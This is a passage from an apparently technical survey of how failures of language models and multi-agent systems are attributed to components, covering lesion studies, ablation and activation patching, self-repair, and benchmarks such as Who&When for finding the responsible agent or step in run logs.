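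Several studies from 2026 damage language models and compare the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. Patients with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly with broken grammar, and those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model sound like a Broca's or Wernicke's patient when it retells Cinderella or explains how to make a sandwich. The search often succeeded, but the Broca and Wernicke sets for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. On other prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, though their language was generally worse. The probability they gave to correct answers on two sets of knowledge questions also typically fell by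 more than half, which counts against a clean boundary between language and other abilities.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to the attention mechanism and in 59.4% after damage to the perceptrons. The mix of symptoms differed reliably between the two, but not by much. The division by depth may be clearer. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) links damage in different regions to different naming errors.

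Architecture can make parts easier to separate. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts version. Each layer of the latter has 64 sub-networks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. The researchers damaged the units most involved in learning each of two types of aphasic speech. The two kinds of damage led to similar declines in test scores in the ordinary model, but the declines were less similar in the mixture-of-experts model. Random damage of the same size also lowered scores, and more damage lowered them further, as Lashley's principle of mass action predicts. But targeted damage consistently lowered scores more in both models, so mass action can't fully explain the declines.

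Most of the entanglement in these studies is between closely related abilities, such as two aspects of language, while most of the separation is between broad kinds of task. This suggests that an investigator may be able to tell a language fault from an arithmetic fault inside a model, but probably not a grammar fault from a vocabulary fault.

Methods for finding modules can also report modules that don't exist. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons into groups that are active on the same inputs, but its procedure requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group, so it would return separate modules even from a thoroughly mixed network. Even double dissociation is not conclusive. Roll and colleagues cite Plaut and Shallice (1993), who showed that graded damage to a small network can produce opposite deficits without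 separate modules.

### Modules that are not sets of neurons

Saha and colleagues argue that many negative results come from looking at single neurons. A network may keep two computations apart in its overall pattern of activity while every neuron takes part in both.

Suppose that task A depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and task B on the difference. With activations of 5 and 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Zeroing the first neuron changes the sum to 3 and the difference to −3, so both tasks suffer. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 instead makes the sum 0 but leaves the difference at 2, so only task A suffers. The system does have two separable modules, but each is a direction in the space of activations that involves both neurons.

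Saha and colleagues find such directions by training a transformation of the activations that separates two chosen functions, then deleting one part to see which function is impaired. They tried this on small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, including some networks that earlier researchers had judged not to be modular. In one of these networks, ablating neurons produced no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks, a score of 0.00. Letting the transformation rotate the activations raised the score to 0.37, and letting it also stretch them raised it to 0.47. Networks with a different activation function scored 0.59 when neurons were ablated without any transformation.

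Syntax and meaning reportedly also separate in language models. The test is less direct, because it checks whether one part of the activations picks out sentences with the same grammatical template and the other picks out paraphrases. This shows that the model stores the two kinds of information separately, but not that a fault in one would leave the other working.

If modules are directions rather than groups of neurons, blaming an internal component is harder in practice. The investigator must choose in advance which two functions to separate and then train a transformation to separate them, so the "component" is partly a product of the investigation. But failing to find specialised neurons is then not a good reason to conclude that a failure has no location.

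### From a map of modules to the cause of a failure

Even if a model has separate modules for different abilities, its failures don't necessarily come from a faulty module. Han and colleagues mention predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel, which can require deduction, a guess at people's motives and some physics. Suppose the prediction is right only if the modules for all three work, and that they fail independently.

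| | Deduction | Motives | Physics | All three work | After perfecting the weakest module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | 64% |
| Model Y | 100% | 100% | 51% | 51% | 100% |

Both models fail about half the time, and both could have the same map of modules. In model Y, every failure comes from the physics module. In model X, every module is somewhat weak, and the model would still fail more than a third of the time if any one of them were perfected. Capability attribution fits model X better, even though the model is perfectly modular. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator needs scores on tasks that use each ability separately.

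Even model Y's physics module may only be undertrained, as the delivery company's customer-service agent seemed to be. Damage to a trained module and too little training can produce the same pattern of scores.

Existing maps are also limited as a way to attribute failures. Han and colleagues drew theirs from items the models got right, so it shows where the models compute correct answers. When a model gets an item wrong, it may be using the same neurons badly or not using them at all. Blaming those neurons would require a repair test on the failed items.

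A decline that looks general can have a local cause, as it did with Claude Code. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the neurons most selective for code, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Llama-3.2-3B solved 29.3% of the problems after losing a random 2% of its neurons, but only 5.3% after losing the 2% most selective for code, even though the problems are in plain English and contain no code.

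## Ablation: what removing a part shows about a failure

Armstrong and colleagues learned what their code neurons did by disabling them and running the model again. In an ablation, an investigator usually picks a task that the model does well, replaces one component's output while the model runs, and measures how much worse the result gets. For an external component, this can be as simple as switching off a tool or a harness setting. A neuron can't be switched off this way because the layers after it always receive some number in its place, so the investigator has to choose that number.

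### Choosing a replacement value

Much of the research on this choice uses one small task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score called a logit. Researchers usually measure success by the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

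The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's output normally varies between 5 and 7, later layers have never received a zero from it and may behave abnormally. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

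Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the output carried about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of false information. For example, if a head's output carries the name "Mary" and is replaced with its output on a sentence about Alice, "Mary" is lost and "Alice" is inserted. Li and Janson search for the constant value that does the least harm, which they call optimal ablation. A constant carries no information about the input, so it already causes all the harm that deletion can. If another replacement that carries no information about the input does more harm, the extra harm must be spoofing.

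The extra harm was large on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the harm under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

Setting activations to zero isn't always the most damaging ablation, though. On Han and colleagues' formal reasoning tasks, it hurt performance much less than substituting activations from an input with a different answer.

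Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They studied neurons that help a model judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false twin. The neutral value for a neuron is the midpoint between its outputs on the two. The dose is then

dose = (replacement − midpoint) / (normal output − midpoint)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes its signal, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2, which pushes it twice as far towards "false" as a real false statement would. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 2, which doubles its signal. Zeroing doesn't remove the signal in either case. Mean ablation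 gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with ones from a related prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the investigator saves its activations.
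2. In the corrupted run, it completes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it completes the Colosseum prompt again, but one component receives its saved activations from the clean run.

If the third run produces "Paris", the component carried information that matters for the answer. To grade partial results, researchers compare the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" in the three runs:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

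With margins of 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the component restores (0 + 4)/(4 + 4), or half, of the difference.

Investigators can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to see which components break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that breaking and restoring are not symmetric. Suppose the answer needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only A to a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Breaking alone therefore misses parts that have backups, while restoring alone misses parts that depend on each other, as in the leave question with both a broken retriever and a weak model.

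The way the prompt is corrupted also affects the results. Some researchers swap in a similar name, as with the Colosseum, and others add random noise to the numbers that represent the original name. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods while looking for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The largest effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. On the Mary and John task, noise made a helpful head appear harmful under some measures. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping names.

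### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the drop in the output can understate what a part was doing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares the direct and total effects of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in the output if every other component stays as it was. The total effect also includes changes caused by later components' responses. Researchers can calculate the direct effect on a logit because each component adds its own numbers to the residual stream.

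McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements and found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect on the output. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since later parts also lose an input they may need. But when they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and perceptrons that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logits. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches parts off during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the source of such robustness.

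Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, the amount that later parts restored. The change in the output therefore reflects only a quarter of the head's direct contribution.

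The formula doesn't explain how the 1.5 came about. At least two mechanisms fit the numbers:

| | From the head | From a later part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later part is a backup, head in place | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Later part is a backup, head removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Later part is a suppressor, head in place | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Later part is a suppressor, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls by 0.5 in both cases. If the other part is a backup, the head was supplying 2.0 and the backup replaced most of it after the ablation. If the other part is a suppressor, it was already cancelling most of the head's output before the ablation, so the head's net contribution was 0.5.

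Rushing and Nanda found suppression of this kind in small sets of late neurons. They also found that some self-repair comes from the model rescaling the residual stream before it computes the logits, rather than from any later part. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. They roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The amount of self-repair also varies too much from token to token to correct for with a fixed multiplier. Removing a useful head sometimes even improves the output.

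Researchers still disagree about whether backup heads are normally inactive. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe them as dormant in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". Removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28 from its normal 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

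Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later parts were active all along. They changed the dose gradually to see whether these parts switch on at some threshold. Of the ten heads in the same GPT-2 circuit that their method could reach, seven changed in proportion to the dose, and all seven were already opposing the main signal before the intervention.

The results were similar in four models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In these models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the true-or-false verdict, and 52 of 81 later components opposed those neurons while 16 reinforced them. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict but +3.9 after a strong enough reversal of the main signal. For the components that fit the pattern, this is good evidence against a switch. But three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit it, and the larger models were tested on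 only one task.

Parts of a model also oppose each other when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written, and it undid more when the previous layer had written more strongly. The next layer may therefore partly cancel a large direct effect. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, but it does repair itself on the Mary and John task, so correction between neighbouring layers can't fully explain self-repair.

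Repair may weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on identical data. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, was still about 0.38 logits worse off. Its normal run involved much less suppression, so there was less to release. It still had some protection, since blocking selected backup heads from adjusting increased the loss by about 0.30 logits in a similar test.

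This makes ablation look more trustworthy on large models, but the trend comes from a single task and from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The same research also found that parts can be badly damaged while the score hardly changes, which matters for finding faults. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the small model at low precision, with deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

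### What brain damage taught psychologists

Neuropsychologists have long drawn conclusions from damaged parts of the brain. When an injury impairs one ability and spares another, they call it a single dissociation. They then look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which would make it a double dissociation. For example, Henry Molaison could repeat a string of digits after brain surgery but could not form lasting new memories. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only a digit or two but learned new material normally. Many psychologists concluded that short-term and long-term memory depend on separate systems.

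The inference assumes that damage only removes function, so that an injured brain works like a healthy one with a piece missing. This assumption fails when a patient learns to read by a new strategy. It also fails in language models, because a spoofed value adds false information and self-repair changes what the other parts contribute. In other respects, models are easier to study than patients, because their weights don't reorganise over months of recovery and a researcher can repeat a lesion on identical copies.

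In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut questioned even the inference from double dissociations. He studied a small network he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud by way of their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete words such as "desk" and abstract words such as "fact". One set of connections led from spelling to a rough meaning, and a second set refined it into a precise one. Damage to the first set harmed abstract words more, while severe damage to the second harmed concrete words more. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network, so the second set could correct early errors in them, but they also depended more on that correction.

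An investigator who saw only the test scores might have wrongly concluded that separate modules handled abstract and concrete words. Plaut also found that individual lesions of the same size and type could have quite different effects, which is a reason not to base a theory on one striking patient.

Defenders of lesion studies reply that they offered a double dissociation only as evidence to weigh with other evidence, never as proof, and that consistent results from several lesions still rule out many hypotheses. Plaut's own network partly supports them. Its two sets of connections did have different jobs, and lesioning them revealed a difference, though the results suggested the wrong jobs. In language models, Rushing and Nanda note that an investigator often needs to know only whether a head matters at all. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides them,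 though complete repair can.

Ablating several parts together can reveal some of what ablating them one at a time misses. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the normal model and once with the three main heads already removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by the probability that a documented backup head ranks above another head, so random guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the normal model scored 0.665. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

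### From a part the model needs to a part that went wrong

When someone uses ablation to explain a failure, the argument usually goes like this:

1. The model normally gets questions of a certain kind right, and disabling part P makes it get them wrong.
2. So the model needs P for questions of this kind.
3. The model has now got such a question wrong without any interference.
4. So P went wrong.

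The second step follows only if the harm came from losing P's information rather than from the value that replaced it. The fourth step would not follow even from a perfect ablation, because in a natural failure P and every other part that the answer needs are in place and running.

In the leave question, suppose that an attention head carries "four days a week" to the point where the model produces a number, and that disabling this head makes the model answer 22. When an undamaged model answers 22, the head may have carried the phrase correctly, and a later perceptron may have failed to calculate four-fifths of the full allowance. The ablation shows one way to produce the wrong answer, but not whether the undamaged model produced it that way.

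A part can also cause failures without being needed for any success, as a suppressor would if it pushed too hard against right answers. Ablating it on questions the model gets right would only raise the margin, so the investigator would have to ablate it on questions the model gets wrong. If the model then answers correctly, the part was preventing the right answer.

A repair test on the failed run matches the claim that a component caused the failure. Activation patching comes close, but its corrupted run often isn't a failure at all. For example, a model that places the Colosseum in Rome is right, and patching in "Paris" shows where the model represents the landmark. Most of the experiments above also start from tasks the model does well, and Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs of statements that the model judged correctly. To repair a real failure, an investigator needs a successful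 run to copy from, such as one where the model correctly answers the same leave question in different words.

A successful repair can point to the wrong part, as a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". When they replace the prompt with random words, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, because that activation already contains the result of the head's work. Parts close to the output will nearly always pass such a test. Similarly, if an engineer replaced a retriever's output with the finished answer, the retriever would seem to be at fault. Finding the earliest part whose repair is enough is more informative. If restoring the head fixes the answer, the fault arose at the head or earlier. If restoring the head does nothing but restoring the neuron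 works, the neuron is more likely to be at fault, though a second fault that bypasses the head would produce the same result.

The repair must also leave other answers unchanged. An adjustment that raised the logit of "18" everywhere would fix the leave question but make many other answers wrong. The investigator should therefore rerun questions that the model got right before the repair, including unrelated ones, and try the same repair on new failures of the same kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar combination of checks for showing how a model does a task: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, the effect carries over to new examples, and patching unrelated states serves as a control.

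If repairing one component corrects most failures of a kind and harms nothing else, the case for blaming that component is strong. If every failure needs a different repair, the model probably has many small weaknesses, which fits better with attributing the failures to overall capability. Finding no repair that works is weaker evidence, because the model may have two faults that need fixing together, or the investigator may have copied activations that don't fit the failed run.

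## Finding the responsible agent or step in a run log

When a system of agents fails, an investigator can usually start from the log, which is simpler than activations and records what each agent did at each step. The investigator tries to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the one that made the run fail. A log can be more than a hundred steps long, and an error may become visible well after the step that caused it, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a program that crashes at step 30 may have received the wrong file name at step 3.

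### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, apply the counterfactual test to steps. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

Here τ is the actual run, τₜ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

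Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead:

t* = the smallest t after which every continuation the system could produce ends in failure

The definitions disagree on this invented log, in which a team of agents answers the leave question:

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the leave rule for someone who works four days a week |
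| 2 | Searcher | Reads only the full-time page and reports "22 days" |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts the answer "22 days" |
| 4 | Checker | Has the job of comparing the draft with the handbook, but approves it unread |
| 5 | Sender | Sends the draft |

Correcting step 2 would have produced the right answer, 18. So would correcting step 4, if the writer can fix a draft the checker sends back. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the searcher is responsible because step 2 came first. Under the other rule, the checker is responsible because failure became inevitable only when it approved the draft. After step 2, the run could still have succeeded because a check was due. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a verifier misses a fact that another agent made up.

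Neither definition settles every case. Suppose the writer would also have rounded 17.6 down to 17. In the test described in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, the investigator corrects step 2 and lets the run continue. The answer is still wrong, so step 2 is not decisive. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which makes step 2 decisive but leaves the writer's weakness undetected.

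The point of no return depends on what the checker can do. If it could never notice a missing page, no continuation after step 2 could succeed, so the searcher is responsible under the formal definition. But Chen and colleagues also explain their definition in terms of roles, which would make the checker responsible because its job was to catch the error. To choose between the two, an annotator has to judge the checker's capability, which can't be determined from one log.

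Some tools have different targets. According to *DCFA* (2026), one looks for mistakes that set off a cascade of errors, and another lists every error in the run.

### How often judges find the step

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 systems on two sets of everyday research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

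Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until they agreed. Their instructions were to "allow for some subjectivity", to choose the most serious mistake if several agents had erred, and to pick an agent rather than answer "undetermined", even if none had made an obvious mistake. The most serious mistake may not be the earliest decisive one, so the labels don't strictly follow the definition.

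The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to act as the judge. Such a judge doesn't rerun anything. It approximates the counterfactual test by reasoning about the log, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) explains. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods:

- **All at once:** the judge receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
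- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

These are the average accuracies over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

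The best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step, and the two results came from different methods. The step accuracy was barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

The judges did better at identifying which agent caused the most failures overall. All three methods identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent, in agreement with the experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges are more useful for statistics across many runs than for diagnosing single runs. But a judge that blamed the web-browsing agent by default would also produce this result.

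Newer models are much better at finding the responsible agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Wendy Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs in Who&When and the right step in 50.8%. On long logs it named the right agent in 82.1% and the right step in 35.7%, whereas GPT-4o had found the right step in at most 8.8%. The new scores are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests that the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, the older Opus 4.8 found the right step in just one more long log than Opus 5 did (39.3% versus 35.7%).

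Some of the remaining errors may occur because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the prompts and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such a log. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including some from a single coding agent. A GPT-4o judge that could look through the records identified 66% of the responsible agents and 30% of the responsible steps. Without the inputs and the system description, it identified 54% and 17%.

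The labels are another source of error. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues had three experts mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they started by writing code.

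Judges only seemed weak because earlier benchmarks accepted one answer, according to In and colleagues. They ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and scored how well the ranking agreed with the experts' from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. Judges can therefore pick out plausible steps, but a ranking earns partial credit, so the score doesn't show that they can find the decisive one. The experts probably also disagreed with each other partly because they were asked for every harmful step instead of the earliest decisive one.

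### Tracing the judge's own mistakes

A judge that names the wrong step may still have had the information it needed to find the right one. Zheng and colleagues looked for that information in the activations of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all far smaller than Opus 5.

The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. They ran each log through the model and saved the activations at the last token of every step, at two places in each layer. They trained a probe at each place to give a high score to the step the experts had labelled decisive and low scores to the others. On a new log, the probe's prediction is the step with the highest score.

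The probes found the labelled step more often than the best of three prompting methods in all seven models, on both short and long logs. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Short logs: prompt | Short logs: probe | Short logs: graft | Long logs: prompt | Long logs: probe | Long logs: graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
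| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The "graft" columns show an attempt to get this information into the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues suspected that some attention heads locate the decisive step, that others write the step number, and that the connection between the two groups is weak. Grafting adds a connection:

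1. Find the locator heads. Just before the model answers, each head divides its attention among the steps in the log. The researchers keep up to five heads whose most-attended step most often matches the expert label on the training logs.
2. Find the writer heads. These are up to five heads whose outputs do most to raise the logit of the step number that the model gives, whether or not it is right.
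3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote for a step, and add a signal to the writer heads that favours the winning step's number.

Suppose the model is about to answer "7", but three of the five locator heads attend most to step 4. The graft then pushes the writer heads towards "4". The graft doesn't need an expert label for the new log, though the researchers needed labels to choose the locator heads.

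Grafting found more decisive steps than any prompting method in all 14 combinations of model and log type. For Qwen 0.5B on short logs, the gain was about nine more correct answers out of 63. Because grafting works like a repair test on an internal connection, these gains suggest that part of the judge's failure comes from how information travels inside the model. But most of the failures remained, and in three of the 14 combinations grafting identified the right agent less often than the best prompt.

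The graft could raise the score even if the connection had never been weak, because any source of better guesses would do the same. Other repairs close to the output have this problem too. A stronger test would also graft in votes from randomly chosen heads, or a guess based only on where decisive steps usually fall, and check that these help less.

The probe results have a similar weakness. A probe is trained on expert labels that the prompted model doesn't get, so the probe may have learned the task itself, or a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that decisive errors in hand-built systems cluster in the early steps and that agents using the web or other outside tools cause about half of all failures, with similar patterns in Who&When. A step's position and the agent's name are probably easy to read from the activations. A probe that had learned only to pick an early step by the web browser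 could therefore beat the prompted model even if the model's activations didn't represent the mistake. A classifier given only the position and the agent's name would show how much of the probe's success this shortcut explains.

A probe that detects real mistakes shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or could use it without help.

General capability also seems to matter. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the commercial models found 25.0% to 39.3% of the responsible steps in long logs, while the seven small models found at most 10.7%. Zheng and colleagues see no clear trend with model size, which is true of the small models. Opus 5's ordinary answers were also more accurate than the best probe of any small model, on both short and long logs. It is unknown whether Opus 5 has a similar gap between its activations and its answers, because its weights are not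 public.

### Counting faults over many runs

A judge examines one run at a time. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, count how often each component misbehaves over many runs. They alter an input in a way that should not matter, for instance by adding artificial fog to a photograph, and check whether each component's output stays consistent. An object detector passes if it reports no new objects, keeps the same labels and places its boxes in nearly the same positions. The scores are:

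FC of component i = failed runs in which i broke a check / all failed runs

α of component i = FC of component i / sum of FC over all components

FC stands for failure contribution, and α is the component's normalised share. Suppose that in 100 failed runs the detector failed a check 80 times and a sign classifier failed one 40 times. Their FC scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are 0.67 and 0.33. If all 40 of the classifier's faults came from badly cropped pictures that the detector passed on, repairing the detector would remove them all, but the classifier's share of the blame would still be 0.33.

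Chowdhury and D'Souza accept this limit and describe the scores as correlational. Their method counts a run as failed if at least one component failed a check, even if the final output was fine. They tested it on image classifiers, text recognition and a vision system for railway maintenance, but not on agent logs. In fog, the railway system's detector scored 0.45, its speed-sign classifier 0.30 and its signal classifier 0.10. Normalised shares should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.85 and those for changes in brightness add up to 1.05, so the published figures are at best a rough ranking.

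Investigators can also count failures by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies seven multi-agent frameworks and presents MAST, a list of 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. A language model can apply the labels, and the paper reports high agreement with human annotators.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer services. They ran the agent with three models. Recall is the share of correct findings that the agent included in its short list.

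| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run | Runs that lost conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

A failure mode can appear in a failed run without causing the failure. Repeated steps are a failure mode in MAST, but more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained them, and an engineer may have good reason to check the same reading twice. Sebin and colleagues therefore compare failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs, and they call it the strongest predictor of failure, though they also list it among the flaws an agent can recover from. This comparison can mislead, because once an agent has reached a wrong diagnosis, any confirmation of it is also incorrect, and the mistake that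 caused the failure may have come several steps earlier.

The category names don't identify causes either. MAST classifies loss of conversation history as a system design failure, yet that failure's frequency ranged from 0% to 24% when only the model changed. Its category for misalignment between agents includes mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action, though a single agent can make that mistake alone. These mismatches account for 13.2 of the category's 32.3 percentage points in the runs that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies.

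Cemri and colleagues say that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Results from changing the systems themselves give this some support. Sebin and colleagues report earlier gains of up to 15.6% from rewriting prompts and up to 53% from structural changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others of the state of the work. But either a better structure or a better model may fix the same kind of failure, so a successful structural repair doesn't rule out a lack of capability.

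### Whether a stronger model would have recovered

Sebin and colleagues describe small early errors that grew into a general collapse in GPT-OSS-120B's runs, while Gemini typically failed because of one isolated problem. Gemini may have recovered better from early errors, or it may have made fewer of them. Because the models did not face the same errors, the comparison can't establish that stronger models recover from errors that defeat weaker ones.

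The log of the leave question has the same gap. It shows that the searcher missed a page and that the checker approved the draft, but not what a stronger checker would have done with the same draft. To find out, an investigator can restart the run many times from just after step 2, using the original model for the remaining steps in some restarts and a stronger one in others. Suppose the original model recovers in 1 of 20 restarts and the stronger model in 16 of 20. Then the searcher's mistake led to failure mainly because the model behind the later agents was weak. If correcting the searcher's report also leads to success in 18 of 20 restarts with the original model, then either correcting the report or using the stronger model is usually enough, and naming a single decisive step leaves out one of these repairs.

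Such a test needs the full state of the run at step 2, including every agent's inputs, the files and the web pages. The Who&When logs don't contain this. Chen and colleagues supply a working copy of each system, and one of their judges uses it to test up to three suspected steps. For each one, it reruns the system to that step, steers the agent away from the mistake and watches the next three steps. This raised accuracy in finding the decisive step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

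The judge stops after three steps because random variation builds up over longer stretches, and because many of the failures came from design problems that correcting one step might not fix. It therefore tests whether a correction helps locally, not whether the whole run would have succeeded. The reruns also kept the original model, so they don't measure what a stronger one would have done. Restarting with a stronger model after step 2 would show only whether that model could recover. To learn whether it would have missed the part-time page too, the investigator would have to restart before the search.

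## General capability: what it is and which failures it explains

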